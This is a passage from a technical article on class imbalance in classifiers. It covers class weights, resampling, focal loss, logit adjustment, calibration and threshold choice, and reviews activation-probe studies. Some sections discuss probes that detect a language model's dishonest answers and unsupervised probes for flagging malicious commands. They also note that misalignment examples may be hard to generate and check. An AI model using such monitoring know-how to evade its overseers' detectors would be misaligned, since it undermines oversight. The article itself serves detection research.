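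Furumai and colleagues tested the components of their method by removing them, but never removed the class weight. Smoothing scores across neighbouring tokens, for example, raised average precision from 0.53 to 0.59 with one model. The smoothing assumes a 0.993 probability that a token has the same label as its neighbour, and treats each token's score as separate evidence.

The class weight also helps the smoothing step, although the paper does not mention this. Suppose 5% of tokens are hallucinated, and ten consecutive tokens give the classifier no evidence either way. Without a weight, it would score each token 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. The smoothing would then count the low base rate ten times, as if it were ten independent signs that the passage is not hallucinated. With a weight of 19, each score would be 0.5, which adds no evidence in either direction. Scores from weighted training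 are poor probability estimates, but they work better for combining evidence across tokens.

### Keeping the extra negatives

Researchers who want to detect a rare behaviour may have thousands of normal examples and only a few of the behaviour itself. They could balance the data by discarding most of the normal examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether this is a good idea.

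The researchers trained probes on Gemma-2-9b to recognise spam in the Enron email collection, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. For each number of positives, they trained once with all available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for honesty) and once with an equal number of negatives. They repeated the runs with ten random seeds and always tested on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

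The table shows the change from using all the negatives, averaged over the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is at a false positive rate of 1%. For the last row, the researchers trained the probes on emails and tested them on text messages.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
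| MASK honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS spam | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

With ten positives or fewer, the extra negatives clearly helped on data like the training data. A simple calculation suggests why. Many linear probes depend on the difference between the class means. If a feature has variance σ² within each class, the variance of the estimated difference is

σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

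where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. With five of each, this is 0.4σ². With five positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.2σ², the same as with ten of each. Unlimited negatives are therefore worth about as much as doubling a balanced data set, at least for estimating the means. They also show a probe how normal examples vary, so that it can avoid features that vary for unrelated reasons. With 50 or more positives the estimates are already fairly good, so there is less to gain.

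This result is evidence against discarding negatives, but not against using class weights. The linear probes and the probes on sparse autoencoder features both used balanced weights. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive had 350 times the weight of a negative. Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that weighting the loss worked better for these probes than sampling the rare class more often.

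Part of the gain may come from a difference in regularisation. These probes used a fixed penalty strength in scikit-learn, which adds the penalty to the summed loss. The total weight is 1,755 for the large set in this example and 10 for the balanced one, so the penalty is about 175 times weaker relative to the loss on the large set. Anyone repeating the comparison should tune the penalty separately for each set, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did in additional runs with a separate pool of labelled examples.

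Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token in a text, behaved differently. They had a lower AUROC on Enron when trained with all the negatives but often reached high recall on balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that large numbers of negatives overwhelm these probes.

The training settings suggest a more specific explanation. The paper lists no class weight for attention probes, and its early-stopping rule ends training after ten passes without an improvement of at least 0.005. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, a probe that predicts the base rate for every example has an unweighted loss of only 0.0048. If the rule tracked that loss, such a probe could never have improved enough to continue, even by becoming perfect. With ten positives, the base-rate loss is 0.035, so the rule could still have stopped a probe that was improving slowly.

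On text messages, adding negatives lowered recall by 0.03 when there were few positives and by 0.06 when there were many. The extra negatives came from one company's ordinary email, and some of what the probe learns from them may not hold for text messages. Anyone who plans to use a probe on a new kind of data should therefore collect negatives from that setting, where normal examples are usually plentiful.

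Both tasks are also easier than many real uses. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails the language model classified correctly when asked and honesty questions it could answer correctly. They did this to test whether a probe can detect something the model represents, and they caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model. A few positive examples may not be enough for a behaviour that is more varied or that the model represents less clearly.

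### Adding synthetic positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write new spam emails based on the one to ten real ones. For the five best probes, adding enough of these emails to double the number of positives worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall at a 1% false positive rate by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 probe designs, tripling the number of positives worked best.

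Larger amounts of synthetic data made the probes worse, especially when there were very few real examples. At 20 times the original number, 95% of the positives are synthetic, and a probe may learn the style of GPT-4o-mini instead of the features of spam. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, even though the procedure rejected exact duplicates.

The effect depended on the probe. The cosine-similarity probe became much worse as the synthetic share grew. It compares an input with the average positive and the average negative, so a large batch of similar emails shifts one of those averages. Sparse-autoencoder probes kept improving at 10 and 20 times the original number. On text messages, three to five times the original number tended to help, but larger amounts did not help consistently.

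Synthetic positives are harder to justify for the rare behaviours that would matter most. Someone can read a generated spam email and judge whether it is realistic. Tyagi and Heimersheim point out that if only a misaligned model could produce examples of its own misalignment, nobody could easily check their quality or variety. The only direct way to test whether synthetic positives help is to hold out some of the few real ones, which leaves fewer of them for training.

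### Whether sparse features help with imbalance

A different representation of the activations might also make a rare class easier to learn. If a sparse autoencoder already has a feature for the rare concept, a probe should need few positive examples to find it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on 113 binary classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines and judging grammar.

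The researchers varied the share of positives in the training set from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, and matched it in the test set. At each step they chose whichever of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, had the highest AUROC on validation data. They then repeated the choice with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the candidates, and compared the test results of the two chosen methods. This imitates the situation of a practitioner who can't look at the test set before choosing.

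Adding the sparse-autoencoder probes did not raise the average test score at any share of positives, although the selection procedure chose them for up to 40 of the 113 tasks in the hardest conditions. One difficulty is that the first step in training these probes is to pick the features whose averages differ most between the classes, and those averages are noisy when there are few positives.

The experiment compares methods at each level of imbalance, so it doesn't measure how much harm the imbalance itself does. A 5% share is also much less extreme than the one positive in 1,751 that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested. Within the range the experiment covers, the evidence supports starting with a well-tuned logistic regression on the activations themselves.

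### Imbalance in probes trained without labels

Imbalance can harm a probe even if it is trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The trainer turns each question into a pair of statements, for example by adding "Yes" to one copy of "Is this command malicious?" and "No" to another. One statement in each pair must be true and the other false, but the trainer does not know which.

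The probe gives the two statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ of being true. CCS minimises the average over all pairs of

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalises a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Such a probe would make the first term zero, but the second term would give it a loss of 0.25.

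A probe could still reach a loss of zero by checking whether the last word is "Yes". To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements. The subtraction removes whatever the "Yes" statements have in common, which includes their truth value if most questions have the same answer.

Suppose true statements lie at +1 along some direction in the activations and false ones at −1, and let π be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". The average "Yes" statement then lies at 2π − 1 and the average "No" statement at 1 − 2π. After each group's average is subtracted, the "Yes" statement minus the "No" statement in a pair is 4(1 − π) if the answer is "Yes" and −4π if it is "No". The variance of this difference is 16π(1 − π).

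| Share of "Yes" answers | Difference if the answer is "Yes" | Difference if the answer is "No" | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.6 | −0.4 | 1.44 |
| 1% | 3.96 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

If 1% of commands are malicious, the two statements in 99% of the pairs differ by only 0.04 along the truth direction. The probe would need weights 50 times larger to be as confident about those pairs as it is on balanced data. It can reach a low loss more easily by using another feature that differs more between the two statements, even one unrelated to truth. A related method takes the direction along which the differences vary most. The variance along the truth direction is proportional to π(1 − π), the same factor that slows a supervised probe, so it is 25 times smaller than on balanced data.

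For any given direction, the subtraction shifts every pair's score by the same amount, so it can't change how that direction ranks the pairs, or its AUROC. Accuracy can fall even if CCS finds the right direction, because the threshold is in the wrong place, but AUROC falls only if the imbalance leads CCS to a worse direction.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured how imbalanced training data affects the AUROC of CCS and several other methods that need no labels for the task itself. In one experiment, the task was to separate safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, most methods had an AUROC of 0.75 or less.

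The other experiment varied the share of correct solutions in a set of school mathematics problems from 0% to 100%. Training only on correct solutions did harm, but training only on incorrect ones did not. The calculation above predicts the same damage in both cases, so subtracting the averages can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps incorrect solutions vary more in how strongly the model represents them as wrong, which would leave some variation along the truth direction even when every solution is wrong.

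These AUROCs somewhat overstate how well the unsupervised probes perform. CCS finds a direction but doesn't determine which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that gave the higher AUROC. They also chose the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified mathematics problems. Both choices require labels that a user of the method would not have.

Canavan and colleagues tried to make the methods more robust by combining several unsupervised predictors and by adding supervised training on an easier task with known answers. Both helped only partly. Balancing the training set would remove the problem in the calculation, but requires the labels that CCS is supposed to do without. Someone with even a few labelled positives can train a supervised probe instead, and use the unlabelled examples as negatives if positives among them are rare enough.

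## Setting class weights and resampling, and what they cost

Engineers usually respond to a rare label by giving positives a larger weight in the loss, or by showing the model more of them. Both change the probabilities the model is trained to output. Whether they also help it rank positives above negatives depends on the model, the data and how long training runs.

### What a weight does to the best prediction

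Take an input whose true probability of being positive is η. If a positive has w times the weight of a negative, the expected loss from predicting p for this input is

−wη ln p − (1 − η) ln(1 − p)

The slope is zero where wη/p = (1 − η)/(1 − p), so the best prediction is

p = wη / (wη + 1 − η)

The odds p/(1 − p) are then w times the true odds, so the logit is too high by ln w. At a base rate π of 0.01, a weight of 99 balances the classes and raises every logit by 4.60.

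| True probability η | True logit | Logit with w = 99 | Output with w = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −6.91 | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.60 | 0.99 |

Every logit rises by the same amount, so the order of the inputs and the AUROC don't change. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the weighted model flags many more inputs than the unweighted one, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The unweighted model would flag exactly the same inputs at a threshold of 0.01.

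A model trained with balanced weights can still predict the same value for every input, but that value is now 0.5 instead of 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, a tiny change in the model's bias makes it flag every input or none, so recall can jump between 0 and 100% during training even though the model has learned nothing.

### How weights can still improve the ranking

This argument assumes unlimited data, no regularization penalty, training to convergence, and a model that can represent any pattern of probabilities. If any of these assumptions fails, class weights can change the ranking.

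Class weights most commonly improve ranking by helping optimisation. A linear probe learns slowly near the constant answer when π(1 − π) is small, and balanced weights raise this factor from 0.0099 to 0.25. If plain gradient descent would have stopped near the constant answer without weights, the weighted model will rank inputs better. Longer training, Adam or a second-order solver can give much of the same benefit without weights.

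The effect of regularisation depends on the same factor. In the earlier one-feature example, the L2 penalty that halved the feature's weight at a base rate of 0.01 would reduce it by only about 4% with balanced class weights. Shrinkage can't change the ranking when there is only one feature, but it can when there are many, because the penalty shrinks some features' weights more than others. Lowering the penalty is a more direct remedy than reweighting the classes.

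A model with limited capacity has to make errors somewhere, and weights decide where. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a higher-order polynomial. For a classifier, the cost of a small error in the logit is proportional to

wη(1 − η) / (wη + 1 − η)

Without weights, an error on an input with η = 0.01 adds a twenty-fifth as much to the loss as the same error on an input with η = 0.5. With w = 99, the two errors add the same amount. Weights can therefore help a simple model separate inputs with a 1% risk from inputs with a 0.1% risk, but the model then fits the inputs most likely to be positive less well.

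With finite data, class weights can help or hurt. A model partly fits the noise in its sample, and weights change which examples it fits most closely. Weights also make the data less informative on average. A common measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For 10,000 examples with 100 positives, giving each positive a weight of 99 and each negative a weight of 1 reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 to 396. If the model can represent the true probabilities and has plenty of data, the unweighted fit is more precise.

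### Weighting, oversampling and undersampling

Repeating each positive 99 times produces the same total loss as a weight of 99. Keeping a random one in 99 negatives produces, on average, that loss divided by 99. All three methods therefore have the same best prediction and the same logit shift of ln w. They differ in how noisy training is and in how much data it uses. For the same 10,000 examples:

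| Method | Examples per pass | Different negatives used | Effective sample size | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting positives by 99 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 396 | 25 |
| Oversampling positives 99 times | 19,800 | 9,900 | 396 | 1 |
| Undersampling negatives | 200 | 100 | 200 | 1 |

The last column gives the variance of the output bias gradient in a random batch, relative to a batch drawn equally from both classes, when the model gives every example the same prediction. With class weights, most small batches contain no positives, and the occasional positive produces a very large step. A weighted batch would need about 800 examples to estimate this gradient as precisely as a balanced batch of 32.

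Weighting is the simplest choice for a probe that a solver fits to all the data at once, because there is no batch noise. For a network trained on small batches, filling each batch evenly from both classes is better. Object detectors that first propose candidate regions often sample similarly, taking one positive for every three negatives, which Lin and colleagues describe as an implicit class weight.

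Oversampling makes it easy for the network to memorise the few positives, because it trains on each one so many times. Randomly altering the copies, for example by cropping images, reduces this risk. Copies of the same example also have to stay within one split. Oversampling before splitting the data will result in testing the model on examples it trained on.

Undersampling makes sense when there are so many negatives that training on all of them is too slow. Using a fixed subset wastes most of the negatives, which does the most harm when there are very few positives, as the probe experiments on spam and honesty showed. Drawing a new subset for each pass avoids most of this waste and amounts to balanced sampling.

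### Focal loss, with one easy and one hard example

A class weight treats all negatives alike, although most of them may be easy. Focal loss instead reduces the loss most on the examples that the model already gets right. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the loss is

−(1 − p_t)^γ ln p_t

With γ = 0 this is cross-entropy. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. Suppose a detector gives a 10% probability of an object to a patch of background and also to a patch that contains an object:

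| Example | p_t | Cross-entropy | Factor (1 − p_t)² | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (easy) | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.01 | 0.0011 |
| Object (hard) | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 1.87 |

With 1,000 such background patches for each object, the background makes up 98% of the cross-entropy but only 36% of the focal loss. The few background patches that look like objects keep nearly all of their loss, which isn't possible with a class weight because it scales the loss of every background patch by the same factor.

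Focal loss distorts probabilities even without a class weight, because it is not a proper scoring rule. At a base rate of 0.01 and γ = 2, the best constant prediction is 0.15. The distortion preserves the ranking and is reversible. For an output p from a model that has reached the best possible focal loss, the true probability is B/(A + B), where

A = (1 − p)²/p − 2(1 − p) ln p

B = p²/(1 − p) − 2p ln(1 − p)

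Focal loss is worth trying when a network faces huge numbers of easy negatives and the labels are reliable. It reduces the influence of easy examples, but mislabelled examples keep their full influence because they are among the hardest to fit. Lin and colleagues note that focal loss does the opposite of a robust loss, which limits the influence of outliers.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment corrects the logits for class frequencies instead of weighting the loss on each example. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) credits the method to 2021 work by Menon and colleagues and by another group, and derives it from Bayes' rule. The probability of a class given the input is proportional to the class's frequency times the probability of that input within the class. Subtracting the log of each class's frequency from its logit therefore gives the prediction that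 would be right if all classes were equally common.

With two classes, the correction subtracts the log-odds of the base rate from the logit. At a base rate of π = 0.01, this adds 4.60, the same shift that balanced weights produce.

The method also has a training version, which adds the log frequencies to the logits inside the loss and drops them afterwards. *BeeTLe* (2023), a paper on predicting which parts of proteins antibodies recognise, derives the binary form, which uses log-odds instead of log frequencies. In a binary network with an output bias, adding −4.60 inside the loss has the same effect as starting the bias at −4.60, which is ordinary training from the base rate. Dropping the offset afterwards raises every logit by 4.60, so the ranking is the same as without the adjustment, unless a penalty acts on the bias. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*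 (2025) likewise finds that gradient descent with logit adjustment is equivalent to gradient descent on plain cross-entropy followed by a change to the biases.

With many classes, the offset also removes an early push against rare classes. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) shows that when a network starts with equal probabilities for all classes and similar features for all examples, the first gradient favours only classes with more examples than average. This push is zero if the starting probabilities match the class frequencies.

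*Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that for the correction to be accurate, the unadjusted model has to be calibrated on the training distribution. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a model's implicit class frequencies can differ from those in the data, so it replaces the class counts in the correction with the model's average prediction for each class. This raised the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on two image benchmarks.

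Logit adjustment is most useful when a model has to choose one of many classes and all classes matter equally. Applying it after training takes almost no extra work, so it is a sensible first thing to try in that case. For a binary detector, it is equivalent to changing the threshold.

### When a network fits all its training data

Byrd and Lipton asked whether class weights still matter for a network that can classify every training example correctly. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 images of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the training data, most weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones on this measure.

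A short calculation shows why the effect fades. Once an example is on the correct side by a large margin m, measured in logits, its cross-entropy is about e^(−m). A weight turns this into

we^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

so a weight of 99 is equivalent to reducing the margin by 4.60. This matters when margins are about 5. But a network that has separated its training data can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits, and next to a margin of several hundred, 4.60 is negligible.

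The effect of class weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted models needed more than 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Class weights may therefore still have a large effect in an ordinary fine-tuning run. In long runs, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect because it limits the size of the logits, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not.

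Undersampling one class, by contrast, shifted the networks' predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back. Weighting and resampling are therefore no longer equivalent once a network fits its data, because removing an example also removes a point that the network has to fit. Byrd and Lipton suggest undersampling as an alternative to weighting for large data sets.

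Later theory supports the main finding but narrows it. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that when a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent eventually reaches the same direction under any fixed positive weights. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there. When the classes overlap, as they do for a probe with many more examples than features, the weights change the final solution, much as a change of intercept would.

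Other papers respond by changing the loss so that weighting keeps its effect. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proposes losses that fall as a power of the margin m, such as 1/m, instead of exponentially. A weight then multiplies the margin by a fixed factor, however large the margins grow. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) multiplies each class's logits by a different factor and proves that, in linear models, this gives rare classes larger margins.

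### Why a larger margin may be only a new threshold

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, study the effect of a larger margin when there are about as many features as examples, as is often the case for probes. They analyse the maximum-margin classifier, which unpenalised logistic regression approaches on separable data. They rebalance by requiring the positives to lie τ times as far from the decision boundary as the negatives.

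They prove that τ changes only the intercept, so the classifier's direction and its ranking of new inputs stay the same. In this setting, changing the threshold would achieve everything that rebalancing does.

A new threshold can still matter a great deal. In their model, each class is a cloud of points with unit variance in every direction, and the class means are 2s apart. Let D be the number of features divided by the number of positives. Their results for very rare positives fall into three ranges:

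| Range | Without rebalancing | With a suitable τ |
|---|---|---|
| D well below s² | Both classes correct | Both classes correct |
| D between s² and s⁴ | Nearly all positives missed | Both classes correct |
| D well above s⁴ | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

For a probe with 4,096 features and 100 positives, D is 41, so rebalancing would be crucial for s between about 2.5 and 6.4. This range is only a rough guide, because the theory leaves out constants and assumes that features vary independently, but activations do not. If s is below the range, the remedy is more positives or better features.

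The best τ grows roughly as 1/√π, where π is the base rate, which suggests a value around 10 when π is 0.01. Because τ is a margin ratio rather than a class weight, setting it to the ratio of class frequencies, 99 in this case, would push the boundary too far.

Lyu and colleagues also explain why overfitting hurts the rare class more. The classifier pushes training points that would have fallen on the wrong side out to the margin, and when there are few positives, it can easily do this for a large share of them. The positives are then far better separated in the training scores than new positives will be. They show the same pattern in a probe that separates true answers from false ones, trained on the language model Llama-3-8B.

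### What the choice of loss changed in experiments

If weights and offsets mostly move the threshold, changing them should affect recall at a threshold of 0.5 much more than AUROC. *Optimizing for ROC Curves on Class-Imbalanced Data* (Lieberman, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 512 combinations of a class weight, an additive logit offset and a multiplicative factor on cat and dog images in a ratio of 100 to 1.

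The additive offset alone explained 95% of the variation in recall at a threshold of 0.5. All three settings together explained only 11% of the variation in AUROC, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.74 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Much of the remaining variation in AUROC is probably due to chance in training, although the fitted curves may also have missed some interactions between settings. Comparing two losses with a single run of each could therefore easily favour the worse one.

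The loss does affect the ranking, though. Lieberman and colleagues trained one network over a range of these settings, giving it the setting as an extra input, and reported consistently better results at high imbalance.

Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, compared six losses for identifying cell types from gene activity. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on three data sets with each loss, using three random seeds, for 162 runs in total. Class-balanced loss, one of the six, weights classes by size, but the weights level off for large classes. LDAM, another, demands a larger margin for rarer classes. The table shows averages over the three data sets and counts a class as rare if it makes up less than 5% of the training cells.

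| Loss | Average F1, all classes | Recall, rare classes | Average precision, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.720 | 0.64 | 0.712 |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.747 | 0.70 | 0.728 |
| Class-balanced | 0.747 | 0.69 | 0.734 |
| Focal | 0.722 | 0.64 | 0.719 |
| LDAM | 0.743 | 0.68 | 0.690 |
| Logit adjustment | 0.705 | 0.69 | 0.700 |

Weighting, class-balanced loss and logit adjustment each raised recall by about five percentage points. Average precision, which does not depend on a threshold, rose by at most 0.022, less than the standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10 across models and seeds. Logit adjustment had the lowest rare-class precision of the six compared. Dong and Zhong conclude that it mainly shifts the decision threshold.

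The averages hide large differences between classes. With cross-entropy, two of the three models never recognised microglia, a type of immune cell in the brain. With weighting or class-balanced loss, one of these two reached an F1 of 0.84 to 0.87. The other did about as well on two seeds but reached only 0.32 to 0.39 on the third.

Two other cell types in the same data set, phagocytes and a subtype of oligodendrocyte, had only three training cells each. All three pretrained models scored zero on them with every loss tested, and confused them with the same neighbouring types. Two simpler classifiers trained directly on the gene data also scored zero on them.

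Dong and Zhong then fitted a balanced linear probe to the networks' activations on the test cells. The probe did better on both types than any of the trained networks, and they take this as evidence that the activations held usable information that training with these losses left unused. But in each round of cross-validation, the probe trained on about 27 cells of one type and 66 of the other, not three. The result suggests that a few dozen labelled cells would help, but it does not show that a better loss could have worked with only three.

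Among the 19 rare classes that at least one loss could recover, those with fewer training cells gained more from switching loss functions (a correlation of −0.77 with the log of the number of cells). This gain is the best of six results minus the cross-entropy result, so it can never be negative. Luck inflates it most for the smallest classes, so the true correlation may be weaker. Dong and Zhong also cite a benchmark by Alsabbagh and colleagues (2023) on similar data, in which random oversampling, rather than undersampling, was the most consistently effective remedy.

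In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) trained ModernBERT, a general-purpose language model, to label the type of attack in 170,623 descriptions of terrorist incidents. The weight on positives ranged from 2 for bombings to 278 for hijackings, but the three rarest types still had F1 scores of only 0.24 to 0.37. Meher concludes that the difficulty comes mainly from a lack of data rather than from the loss function.

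The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. With a weight of 278 and a threshold of 0.5, the network should flag any incident with more than about a 0.4% chance of being a hijacking, giving high recall and many false alarms. Instead it found 40 of 154 hijackings and flagged only 0.3% of negatives across the three rare types. The effect of the weights may have faded, as in Byrd and Lipton's networks, or the weights may never have taken effect as intended. Meher reports no unweighted run for comparison.

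The network's scores may rank incidents of these types better than the reported AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.67 indicate, because those AUROCs appear to have been computed from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores. An AUROC computed that way equals (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2. For hijackings, that is (1 + 0.26 − 0.003)/2, or 0.63, which matches the reported figure, and the formula also reproduces the other two. Meher says that better thresholds might recover some of the loss.

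ConfliBERT, a model pretrained on texts about armed conflict, did much better on the same task, with F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.70 on the three rare types. Better features may therefore help where a large class weight has not.

### The damage to probabilities

Medical statisticians have studied the drawbacks of these corrections most closely, because doctors use predicted risks directly. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that correcting for imbalance left clinical models poorly calibrated, with exaggerated risks for the rarer outcome, and did not improve discrimination. In later simulations by Carriero and colleagues, uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as corrected ones.

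We would expect this result from the logit shift, because w = 99 turns a patient's 1% risk into a prediction of 50%. The fraud detector described earlier has the same problem.

Overfitting makes the predicted probabilities even less accurate. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 500 features, Lyu and colleagues chose the τ with the lowest average error over the two classes, then measured the mean squared difference between predicted and actual probabilities. It was 0.001 for balanced classes, 0.12 when 10% of examples were positive, and 0.18 at 5%, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4 in the probability. Part of this error comes from deliberately shifting the boundary, and part comes from the overconfidence of a classifier that has fitted every training point.

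### Undoing the shift

If a model has reached the weighted optimum, subtracting ln w from its logit restores the true probability. For an output q, this is the same as computing

η = q / (q + w(1 − q))

With w = 99, the correction subtracts ln 99 ≈ 4.60 from the logit. An output of 0.5 (logit 0) becomes 0.01 (logit −4.60), and an output of 0.9 (logit 2.20) becomes 0.083 (logit −2.40). With several classes, the correction subtracts the log of each class's weight from that class's logit.

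The same correction works for a model trained on resampled data, or for one that will be used at a different base rate. *Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the general offset, which is the log-odds of the training base rate minus the log-odds of the new one. For a model trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives, the offset to subtract from its logit is 4.60 at a base rate of 0.01 and 6.91 at 0.001. This assumes that positives and negatives each look the same in both settings.

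Subtracting ln w is wrong if the weight did not have its full effect. In a network that has fitted its training data, the effect may have faded, and the subtraction would make the probabilities far too low. PyTorch's CrossEntropyLoss can also weaken the effect by dividing each batch's loss by the sum of the examples' weights. With 1% positives and batches of 32, a weight of 99 acts like one of about 27, so the right amount to subtract is ln 27, or about 3.3. The formula also fails when synthetic positives differ from real ones.

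The corrected probabilities are therefore worth checking on held-out data with the natural base rate. Their average should be close to the share of positives. If it isn't, you can estimate the shift by fitting a new intercept to the held-out logits, or an intercept and a slope if the model is also overconfident. With 100 held-out positives, the intercept has a standard error of at least 0.1, or a relative error of roughly 10% in a small probability.

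### Choosing the threshold from the costs of errors

The simpler course is to leave the loss unweighted and let the costs of errors set the threshold. Let a miss cost C_m and a false alarm C_f. Flagging an input risks a false alarm with probability 1 − η, and leaving it unflagged risks a miss with probability η. Flagging is cheaper when ηC_m exceeds (1 − η)C_f, so the threshold is

η > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

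If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. A model with w = 99 and a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions. Someone who chooses balanced weights at this base rate and keeps the default threshold has therefore assumed that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, probably without meaning to. That ratio came from how rare the positives are, which doesn't determine how bad a miss is.

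Suppose a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold should then be 1/21, or 0.048, for an unweighted model and 99/119, or 0.83, for the weighted one. If 1,000 inputs each have a 3% chance of being positive, the weighted model outputs 0.75 for each, so a threshold of 0.5 flags them all. This catches 30 positives, which justifies at most 600 false alarms, but it causes 970.

A change in the cost ratio requires only a new threshold, but a team that built the costs into the loss may feel it has to retrain. When nobody can estimate the costs, the limit is often how many cases people can review. If they can check 50 a day, the threshold should be the score that about 50 inputs a day exceed. This rule needs only a good ranking, so it works equally well with weighted and unweighted scores.

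## Measuring whether the scores separate the classes

Suppose 1% of inputs are positive. One model outputs 0.01 for every input. Another outputs 0.6 for every positive and 0.4 for every negative.

| Measure | Constant 0.01 | 0.6 for positives, 0.4 for negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.056 | 0.511 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 99% | 100% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

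The 0.6/0.4 model separates the classes perfectly, yet its cross-entropy is nine times the constant's, and its normalised score is about −8. Its loss is high because it gives a 40% probability to inputs that are never positive. Loss depends on both calibration and discrimination, so a high or low loss alone doesn't show how well a model separates the classes.

### Splitting a loss into reliability and resolution

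In 1973 A. H. Murphy, who later reconstructed the Finley affair, split the Brier score into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To compute them, group the examples by the probability that the model gave them. If group k holds a share s_k of the examples, its forecast is P_k and its observed frequency of positives is f_k, then

reliability = Σ s_k (P_k − f_k)²

resolution = Σ s_k (f_k − π)²

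uncertainty = π(1 − π)

Reliability is the calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution is what Berta and colleagues call sharpness, and higher is better. The table adds Finley's forecasts, treating "tornado" as a probability of 1 and "no tornado" as 0.

| Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.16 |
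| Finley, as 1 and 0 | 0.01857 | 0.00254 | 0.01786 | 0.03389 |

The 0.6/0.4 model has the highest possible resolution, equal to the uncertainty, so its Brier score is entirely calibration error. Finley's score is almost twice the constant forecast's score of 0.01786 because he was far too certain when he forecast a tornado. Replacing his forecasts with the observed frequencies of 28% and 0.85% removes the reliability term and lowers his score to 0.0153, below the constant forecast's.

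*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) gives a method that works for other scores too. It scores the model's forecasts, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast of π. Reliability is how much recalibration improves the score, resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant, and uncertainty is the constant's score. For the 0.6/0.4 model under cross-entropy, the three scores are 0.511, 0 and 0.056, so reliability is 0.511 and resolution is 0.056. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition to strictly proper scores for targets with several classes.

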